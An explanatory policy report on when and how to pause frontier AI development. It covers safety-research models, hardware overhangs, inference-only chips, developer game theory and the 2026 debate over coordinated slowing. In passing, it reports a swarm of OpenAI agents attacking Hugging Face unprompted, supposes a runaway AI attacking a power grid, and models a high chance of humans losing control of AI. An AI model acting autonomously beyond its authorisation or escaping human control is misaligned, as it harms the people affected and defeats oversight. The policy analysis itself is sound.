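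The timing rule treats *k* as known, but nobody has measured how much protection a year of safety research provides. Gan examines what a regulator can promise without knowing *k*. In his model, an AI laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. The regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling of about 1 percent. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might need roughly that long to catch up.

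The model begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan works out whether the regulator can keep both promises as follows:

1. Without protection, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling.
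2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so this work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months in total, the original 18 plus 12.
5. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the necessary work takes more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

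The laboratory also has to develop the models within those 30 months, so the true requirement is somewhat higher. Gan proposes a policy he calls learn-then-replay, in which the laboratory first uses all its computing power for safety research and then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Computing power quadruples in a year in his scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of one-half, and use the rest for more safety research.

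This policy works if safety research is at least about 70 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as assumed, customers lose only 4.1 percent over five years under a version of the policy that begins with 7.5 months of learning.

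These numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, not from measurements, so a regulator cannot use them to determine the risk. The model is more useful for showing that a regulator can credibly promise to limit both risk and delay only with evidence that safety research works. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator has to break one of those promises.

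Gan's ceiling on monthly hazard also limits how late Bostrom's pause can come. Research on a more advanced system may be more productive, and its results have less time to become obsolete. But if the hazard exceeds the ceiling before the pause begins, pausing cannot undo that. A regulator who cares about the danger during development, and not only at launch, may have to halt development earlier.

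How the laboratory uses its computing power during a pause matters as much as how long the pause lasts. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving models, which governments could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference (running existing models). Compliance is relatively simple to check, but the requirement leaves no computing power for safety research, so the launch risk may hardly fall. The group presents the pause as a first step towards more effective measures that are harder to carry out.

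### Stored-up computing power

During a halt, manufacturers may keep making more and better chips. When the halt ends, developers could use all this computing power at once and advance much faster than they would have without the halt. People who study AI call this a hardware overhang. If the supply of computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it grows 16-fold during a two-year halt. Bostrom adds that researchers may also find more efficient ways to train models, and that society will have missed the chance to adapt to intermediate systems before stronger ones arrive.

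AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhangs in other technologies and reported finding none. A reader replied that many technologies probably develop no overhang because their main constraint is research on the technology itself. The main constraint on AI may instead be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. If so, the lack of historical examples is only weak evidence about AI.

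The supply of chips would probably grow more slowly during a halt, because nobody would buy them to train the next model. It would still grow, since customers would want more computing power to run existing models. The size of the overhang, meaning the extra computing power available for training when the halt ends, therefore depends on whether chips bought to run models can also train them.

Stored-up computing power is dangerous only if developers can use it to make models more capable all at once. It is an advantage in Gan's learn-then-replay policy, because the laboratory can follow the old path with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety. A regulator could get the same benefit by ending the halt gradually and limiting how fast models become more capable, but it would then need as much control after the halt as during it.

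An overhang can also cause problems before a halt ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) imagines that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while continuing safety research. Their computing power keeps growing even if both comply, so a secret project could take less time to reach the frozen frontier in the fifth year than in the first. An agreement that is safe at first may therefore become unsafe unless inspectors get faster at detecting violations.

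*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a halt that restricts more than training. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new ones. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or helps developers train models across scattered machines. People could still run existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

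The limits on research would reduce the overhang in methods, but the supply of chips could still grow inside the monitored data centres. These limits would also be harder to enforce than limits on hardware, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but cannot easily tell whether a researcher has thought of a better way to train a model.

### Chips that cannot train models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to limit the hardware overhang directly. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a statistician and a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. They suggest a pause of about ten years that includes both the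 United States and China.

The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. Older chips that can train models would remain in use at first, so inspectors would have to register them and check how they were being used. Governments would phase out these older chips as inference-only chips became available.

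Cheating on a large scale would be difficult. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A government doing the same in secret would have to hide that many chips, or pretend for months that they were serving customers. He acknowledges that the tools for checking this are still under development.

The plan deals well with the hardware overhang because a growing stock of inference-only chips would not help anyone train a new model. It deals less well with improvements in training methods. If developers learned to train models with half as many chips each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 100 after ten years, which a cheat could easily hide. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge this problem in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, writing that the pause could last a decade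 or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Existing models would still carry state hazard, since people could use inference-only chips to run a model that helps with cyberattacks. Holliday suggests that manufacturers could make chips that run only approved models. Some chips already have a model built in. They are not very attractive to buyers now because developers replace their models so often, but a pause would keep the chips useful for longer. However, a fault discovered later might be impossible to correct without replacing the chip.

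The plan would also make a halt harder to reverse. Developers could resume training the day after a ban ended, but if manufacturers had stopped making training chips and governments had retired the old ones, the industry might need years to rebuild. That delay would prevent a sudden leap but also prolong the halt after people had decided to end it. Under the timing rule, governments would therefore have to decide to resume well before the launch risk reached its target.

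### Whether safety research would continue

Another objection to a halt is that safety research depends on AI continuing to advance. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had no system remotely like a general intelligence to study, and they spent much of their time on theory and small experiments. Some opponents of a halt consider that period a failure and expect research during a halt to be similarly poor.

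The comparison is less convincing now. If development stopped at the 2026 frontier, researchers would have very capable models to study, with many unexplained faults. Their findings would also no longer risk becoming obsolete when developers release the next model. But the most important faults may appear only in future systems, as Bostrom assumes in his case for a late pause.

The objection matters because it concerns *k*, the rate of safety progress. Suppose a halt reduces that rate from 20 to 5 percent a year. With a starting risk of 30 percent and a background hazard of 2.5 percent, waiting is no longer worthwhile. If only extinction counts, the same slowdown lengthens the best wait from about 20 years to about 55. People who disagree about morality would therefore draw opposite conclusions from learning that safety research is slow.

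Governments can influence this rate, for example by requiring laboratories to move computing power from capability research to safety research, as in one of the rules Gan studies. A ban on training chips would need an exception, because much safety research involves retraining models to see how their behaviour changes. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, supporters of the chip proposal suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for chips that can train models, which could host this research. Those running a preserve would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is often difficult. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

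### A halt that never ends

A temporary halt may become permanent, either because a government formally bans AI or because officials keep extending the halt. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the immediate danger may seem more important than the distant benefits, and officials may postpone the launch again. This could happen even if everyone is consistent, because the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and others will have replaced them by the time they are old.

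The timing rule can include this risk if a permanent halt is treated as equally bad as a failed launch. A 1 percent chance each year that the halt becomes permanent then adds one percentage point to *m*. The best wait falls from 5 years to 3.5 if the deaths of existing people count, and from about 20 years to 9 if only extinction counts. Many people would consider a permanent halt much less bad than extinction, since humanity would survive and could change its mind later. For them, the risk would shorten the best wait by less.

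How likely a halt is to last depends on who imposes it. If one leading company pauses alone, the pause probably ends when a competitor catches up. A government's ban can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that opposes AI in general. The features that make a ban effective also make it harder to end. Bostrom thinks the danger of a lasting halt is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, because development could not continue in any country.

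*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. This is a serious objection to a world government, but the chip proposal requires only an agreement between states and control over a few suppliers. Its inspectors would mostly visit factories and data centres. The objection becomes stronger if training gets so efficient that inspectors have to search offices and homes. In Bostrom's extreme case, a ban lasts until people can build dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, at which point nobody could enforce it.

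Supporters of a halt reply that it need not have a fixed length. Some would lift a ban on superintelligence once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. This condition would prevent a halt from ending just because a date had arrived, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. If the answer is none, the halt will never end, because the launch risk in the timing rule approaches zero without reaching it. In the earlier illustrations, the right moment to resume comes at a risk of 11 percent by one moral standard and 0.5 percent by the other. Unless a government says which level it is aiming for, it cannot tell the public what would end the halt.

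## How rivals and allies change the decision

A halt with a well-chosen end date can still fail if only one developer follows it. The threshold rule accounts for rivals only crudely, through a lower *e*, for example when users move to another company's assistant with the same flaw. But the rival is deciding at the same time, and each company's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do.

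### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B are building similar systems, and each has to decide whether to pause or continue. If both continue, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. As in the running example, a developer that pauses loses 8, and if both pause they avert 80 percent of the expected loss from the catastrophe. If only one pauses, it averts 20 percent, because the other still builds much the same system. The one that continues also gains a lead worth 6, which the other loses.

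The table shows each developer's expected loss, so lower numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A loses 12, B loses 12 | A loses 30, B loses 10 |
| **A continues** | A loses 10, B loses 30 | A loses 20, B loses 20 |

If B pauses, A loses 10 by continuing and 12 by pausing. If B continues, A loses 20 by continuing and 30 by pausing. A therefore does better to continue in either case, and so does B. Both continue and lose 20 each, although each would lose only 12 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both continuing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

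If the developers pause together, the pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 10 percent. If A pauses while B continues, A gives up 14, including the value of its lost lead, and averts only a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe. Pausing is then worthwhile for A only if the probability is above 70 percent, although the danger is the same.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety problems as games, includes a manager who must choose between delaying a release to finish safety work and rushing because a competitor is weeks away from releasing a similar system. Rushing while the competitor delays would bring a dominant market position and a huge bonus, but if the manager delays and the competitor rushes, the manager could lose the team. Some of these rewards are personal, so the people who decide may be more tempted to rush than their company's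 interests would justify.

#### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

If the lead is worth 2 instead of 6, a developer that continues alone loses 14, which is worse than the 12 it would lose by pausing with its rival. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does, so they face a coordination problem with two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both continue. In this example, this happens whenever the lead is worth less than 4.

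Distrust can still keep both developers from pausing, even though neither cares much about leading. A should pause only if it is more than 75 percent confident that B will pause too.

Verification has a similar effect without making the lead less valuable. Suppose the pause is due to last a year, inspectors find any breach after three months, and the other developer then resumes at once. If gains and losses build up evenly over the year, a developer that cheats has its advantage for only a quarter of the year.

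| Case | A's loss if it continues while B pauses | A's loss if it pauses while B continues | A should pause if its confidence that B will pause is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead worth 6, no verification | 10 | 30 | Never |
| Lead worth 2, no verification | 14 | 26 | 75% |
| Lead worth 6, breach discovered after three months | 17.5 | 22.5 | 31% |

The inspectors can be fairly slow and still deter cheating. With a lead worth 6, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for almost ten months of the year. With a lead worth 14, a little over five months is enough. But these figures apply only if a lead grows gradually. If a few weeks of secret work could secure a permanent advantage, inspectors who needed three months would discover the cheating too late.

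### Racing to release first

Developers also compete over when to release a system. In a preemption game, whoever moves first gets an advantage, so each player plans to move just before the other. Fear of being second can then lead one developer to release earlier than either would have chosen on its own.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two competing firms choosing when to release their AI systems. The systems improve with development time, but with diminishing returns. Better systems do less harm to society, but the firms ignore that harm. In the main numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market, and both firms value later profits less than earlier ones. The unit of time is arbitrary.

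1. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay in profits.
2. If both firms planned to release then, each could take 70 percent of the market instead of half by releasing slightly earlier.
3. The other firm would respond by planning to release earlier still.
4. This continues back to time 0.38. Any earlier, a firm would earn more by letting its rival go first, improving its own model until 2.40 and taking the remaining 30 percent.

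The best release time for society is 2.64. Reducing the first firm's advantage helps a great deal. Under Qi's formula, a first firm that got only 55 percent of the market would release at about 1.05.

| Policy | Release time | Quality, as a share of the maximum | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Compulsory wait of 0.19, as Qi analyses it | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
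| Credible promises by both firms to wait | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

A minimum standard works best because it prevents firms from releasing a poor model early. Promises work almost as well if each firm can see whether the other is keeping them and can punish a breach, but otherwise the firms ignore them. Qi sees Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause as evidence that such promises fail under competition.

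#### When compulsory delays backfire

Qi argues that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it makes matters worse if firms may not change the model during the wait. A firm would finish earlier to keep its place in the race, then release on the same date as it would have without the wait, but with a less developed and more harmful model. Qi adds that a delay would improve quality if firms could keep working on the model, and that a review might be worthwhile if it screened out bad models.

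However, the result does not follow from the preprint's own profit formula. A wait that applies to both firms postpones the leader's and the follower's profits equally, so it does not change when either firm wants to finish. They would complete the same models on the same dates as without the wait, and release them later. The delay does backfire if something outside the rule fixes the release date, such as a foreign rival that does not have to wait. A firm that wants to match that rival's date has to stop work sooner.

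Qi's evidence that companies release together is also weak. Qi cites four frontier models released in November 2025. But in Qi's economic model, a firm whose rival released at time 0.38 would earn 40 percent more by waiting until time 2.40 than by releasing at the same time as its rival, so one firm should release long after the other. The first firm would still release much too early, so the case for a minimum standard still holds.

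A more serious limitation is the assumption that better models are safer. This assumption fits an assistant that makes fewer mistakes after more testing. But if an assistant gets better at breaking into networks as it improves, extra development time could increase the harm.

#### When everyone shares the catastrophe

A company that waits can usually learn from a rival's first mistakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advantage disappears if the first mistake ruins everybody. Suppose company A is sure that company B will launch a system next month with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that A's own system is equally dangerous. A faces the same 20 percent chance whether it launches first or lets B do so, so only the benefit of being first affects its choice, however large the catastrophe would be.

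The risk no longer cancels out if developer A's restraint might persuade developer B to wait, or if one developer's system is safer than the other's. The possibility that one system is safer can also encourage a race. If each developer believes it is the more careful one, each has a public-spirited reason to finish first, even though at least one of them is wrong.

OpenAI's charter offers one way to reduce the fear of coming second. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company that expects to join the winner has less to lose by being slow, though OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's values qualified.

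The same paper reports that AI laboratories worry that working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny. Competition law normally protects customers from companies that agree to hold back products, and a joint pause is such an agreement. In Qi's model, adding competitors leads companies to release AI earlier, so a merger could make AI safer but raise prices. Governments could avoid that trade-off by permitting narrow agreements on safety while keeping the companies separate.

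### The power to act alone and the power to veto

Even people who all want the same thing can make bad decisions when any one of them can act for the group. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who each care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

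Suppose five agencies can each order a company to switch off its AI assistant, and the assistant is in fact safe. Each agency has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking that a shutdown is wise. The chance that at least one of them orders it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the agency that orders the shutdown is likely to be the one that most overestimated the danger.

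The opposite problem arises when everyone has to agree. Suppose the assistant is dangerous, all five agencies must approve a halt, and each has a 90 percent chance of approving. The chance that all five approve is only 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

| Who can order the halt | Chance of halting a safe system | Chance of halting a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agency | 41% | More than 99.9% |
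| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote does well in both cases, but all of these figures depend on the agencies making their mistakes independently. If they rely on the same faulty test, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always agree, then under any voting rule the chance of a needless halt is 10 percent and the chance of a needed halt is 90 percent.

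An agency that can act alone should demand more evidence than it would if it were the only one deciding. Each agency would have to cut its own chance of ordering a needless shutdown to about 2 percent to bring the group's chance back down to 10 percent. An agency with a veto should instead be slower to use it. Each agency would have to approve a needed halt about 98 percent of the time for the halt to have a 90 percent chance of going ahead.

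An agency that wants to act alone can also learn from what the others have done. Suppose a halt seemed 50 percent likely to be necessary before anyone investigated, and each agency judges correctly 90 percent of the time. One agency's finding of danger raises the probability to 90 percent. If the other four have independently found no danger, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. Their inaction is much weaker evidence of safety if they have not investigated.

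*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a rule of conforming to the group, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. Some of the most valuable decisions have come from people who acted on their own judgement. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve thalidomide, a drug already sold in other countries that turned out to cause severe birth defects. But people are more likely to remember dissenters who were right than those who were wrong, so famous cases cannot show how often dissenters are right.

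The rules currently make it easier to spread a dangerous AI system than to stop one. A single developer can publish a model's weights for everyone, so the first row of the table describes the risk that somebody does so by mistake. A worldwide pause needs every leading developer or government to agree, so it belongs in the last row. Developers should therefore be more hesitant to publish than their own estimates suggest, and governments should be more willing to join a pause than they would be if only their own approval were needed.

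#### Whom a restriction delays

A company that alone withholds a model may delay its allies more than its enemies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that withholding delays only those who cannot get a similar capability elsewhere. Suppose well-funded attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute, while the hospitals and small firms that defend themselves against attacks take a year. If the chance of finding one stays constant over time, 86 percent of the attackers will have a substitute after six months, but only 39 percent of the defenders will. The paper does not conclude that publishing is better, because publishing could also help opportunistic criminals who would never have found a substitute, and some losses would be irreversible.

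One compromise is to give a new model to defenders first, so that attackers stay one generation behind until the public release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies this choice and finds that the benefit depends on the gap between the two generations, not on how capable the new model is. If the new model is only slightly better, early access gives defenders little advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

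A state that cannot persuade a rival to pause might try to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. States could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already largely describes the great powers' situation.

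The best argument for the proposal is that it makes racing less rewarding. A government has less to gain from starting a project if it expects others to wreck it before completion. Like reducing the value of a lead from 6 to 2, this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. The threat may also work without anyone carrying it out. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states agree on which responses are proportionate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

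The main objection is that sabotage rewards those who strike early. Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because a country with missiles hidden in submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it can wait and see whether a warning is real. Sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, and it becomes harder once the rival has copied its model's weights or moved its computers underground.

The running example shows how strong this incentive can be. The company did better to act at once than to wait a month for a perfect test when the delay halved the share of the loss that it could avert. Suppose a state faces the same figures, with a 20 percent chance that a rival's project is dangerous and a cost of 8 for sabotage. It should attack now rather than wait a month for its spies to learn for certain whether the danger is real, even though four times out of five it will have attacked a harmless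 project.

The result reverses if the state loses more than 10 by sabotaging its rival, for example because the rival is likely to retaliate. Fear of war therefore encourages patience. Anyone who wants to make the system safer faces a tradeoff, because quiet cyberattacks are less likely than bombs to start a war, but states will be tempted to use them on weaker evidence. This is because states lose less by using them.

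The unilateralist's curse applies too, because any one of several states could attack a harmless project by mistake. Developers who expect attacks will hide their work, which makes it harder to verify a pause. Inspections could reduce the danger by showing that a project is harmless, but they would also show potential attackers where to aim.

### The dispute over coordinated slowing

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for a joint slowdown. The most detailed plan came from the chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for urgency. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Amodei did not propose a halt. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, through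 three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step would provide the verification that the pause game needs, at least among the companies that accept it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the second might require limited exemptions from antitrust law. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

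#### Companies for and against

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how other executives responded. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, and OpenAI accepted outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay and had earlier suggested that competitors test one another's models, since they have the expertise and an incentive to find faults. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

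Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it could be liable for harm. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought that market forces were enough. In effect, they denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is good when the harm falls mostly on the company responsible, as when a faulty assistant drives away its customers. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the company would bear only a small part of the loss and could not pay for the rest.

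Other critics suspected the motives of those calling for a slowdown. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that the real issue was the cost of racing to build the largest models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that regulating frontier laboratories would let established firms write the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei's plan did nothing to control the regulators. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of organisations to control it.

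These suspicions are reasonable, but they apply to both sides, since Nvidia sells more chips when companies race. They are a reason to have people outside the companies do the verification, but they are not evidence about how dangerous the models are.

Public agreement did not bind anyone. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have tested them all thoroughly, but without common standards its competitors could not tell whether it was slowing down.

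#### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". If the lead is that valuable, continuing is the best response in the pause game to anything China does. Amodei's company, Anthropic, takes a similar view of the stakes. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The more valuable each side thinks the lead is, the better verification has to be before either can safely pause.

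China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as fearmongering. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The objection is serious because a pause that freezes everyone's position favours whoever is ahead. Suppose a race would give each country an equal chance of finishing first, while a pause would keep the United States in front. With the figures from the pause game, China would gain 8 from the lower danger but lose the value of the lead. It should accept a pause if the lead is worth 6 and refuse if it is worth 10. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during a slowdown, which protects the American position but makes the offer less attractive to China.

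The two governments agreed on some smaller measures. In September they decided to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. These measures don't limit how fast either country develops AI, but the reporting channel could still prevent a disaster, for instance by letting one government explain that a runaway AI system, not its army, had attacked the other's power grid.

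Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that a country will slow down only if it believes the other will too. Strand's account is more hopeful than Trump's because it describes a coordination problem that trust or inspections could solve.

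#### How far one country can slow down

Without an agreement, the United States can slow down only for about as long as its lead lasts. Gan's 12-month limit on delay came from the same kind of estimate. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap may be even narrower when measured by performance. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in one ranking in March 2026.

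On 30 November, after Anthropic had delayed its next training run, Amodei (2026) called for binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that breaks the rules could endanger the public. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety research would be exempt, so developers could keep making the model safer during the wait.

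Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add less than three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, provided that companies could make no progress on the next model during the waits. That is close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for, but it would use up the whole American lead.

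*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, possible only through an international agreement. Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

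Their disagreement depends on how long safety research needs and on how China would respond to a pause. In the pause game, pausing for a year while the rival continues lowers a developer's payoff by 10 compared with continuing, so a one-month pause lowers it by about 0.8. A year-long agreement would raise it by 8, so the one-month pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of such an agreement by more than about 10 percentage points. Nobody has tried such a pause, so estimates of China's response rely on its government's statements and its record in other negotiations.

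## Setting triggers in advance, and what happened when AI companies stopped

Two developers that want to pause together have to agree on what would start and end the pause. A company acting alone has to decide the same things, and it will usually decide them better before an emergency than during one. It can do so by setting a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that calls for a stated action. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed major work in 2026, so we can compare their promises with their actions.

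### Why people decide in advance

The people who order an intervention feel its drawbacks immediately, while much of the harm it prevents would have come later and to others. Suppose the company with the AI assistant would bear only a quarter of the loss from a break-in, or 25 of the 100. Its threshold for intervening then rises from 10 percent to 8 / (0.8 × 25), or 40 percent. At a 20 percent probability of harm, its managers would prefer to leave the assistant alone, although restricting it would be better for everyone taken together.

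On the day of a warning, people also disagree about the evidence. An engineer might put the probability of harm at 12 percent and a sales manager might put it at 8 percent. Their estimates are close, but they fall on opposite sides of the 10 percent threshold, and neither person can prove the other wrong. If they had agreed months earlier to act when the running total from the weekly records search reached 3, they would only have to check the total.

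Promises also become less attractive when it is time to keep them. If the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will ever have to restrict the assistant, promising to do so has an expected cost of 0.4. If it does have to restrict the assistant, the cost is 8, twenty times as much, and the company has already benefited from the trust that the promise earned. Economists call this time inconsistency. In the example above, restricting the assistant gives the company an expected loss of 9, against 5 for doing nothing. The company will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 4 in fines, customers or staff by breaking it.

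### The parts of a usable trigger

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described what he called if-then commitments. In these, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are missing. Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about AI could still agree on such promises, because they protect people who expect the capability soon and seem no burden to people who think it is decades away.

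To be usable, a trigger needs five parts. For the assistant, they might be:

- a measure, such as the running total of suspicious weeks
- a threshold, such as a total of 3
- an action, such as cutting the assistant off from other machines within a day
- a responsible person, such as the head of security, who can order this without asking the sales department
- a condition for resuming, such as a repair that an outside tester has tried and failed to defeat.

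Knight Capital's warning emails were a rough indicator of trouble, but nobody was responsible for acting on them. The swine flu programme had an action and people in charge of it, but no date or condition for reconsidering it.

The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. If a capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, the company has to start building them when the capability is a quarter of the dangerous level, and it has to test often enough to notice when the capability gets there. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.

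A company needs a way to correct bad triggers, but if it can rewrite them overnight, it has hardly committed to anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate sections on who is responsible for managing risk and on how the company may change the framework. One safeguard would be to let stricter rules take effect immediately but require several months' notice before loosening any. Managers could then still relax a rule, but not as soon as it became inconvenient.

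### When a trigger causes a rush

On 1 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops share trading when prices move too far in one day. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7 percent, the market closed for the day. The rule was public and required no judgement to apply.

The index fell by 5 percent on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and trading paused. The index was down 7 percent within about seven minutes of reopening, and the market closed. On 7 January it fell that far again, and the market closed within about two minutes of reopening, after less than 15 minutes of trading in all. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

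The usual explanation is a magnet effect, which works in steps:

1. Some investors want to sell during the day but are in no hurry.
2. As the fall approaches 5 percent, they realise that they may soon be unable to sell, so they sell immediately.
3. Their sales push prices closer to the threshold, which gives other investors the same reason to hurry.
4. After the first halt, only two percentage points separate the market from closing, so the rush is worse.

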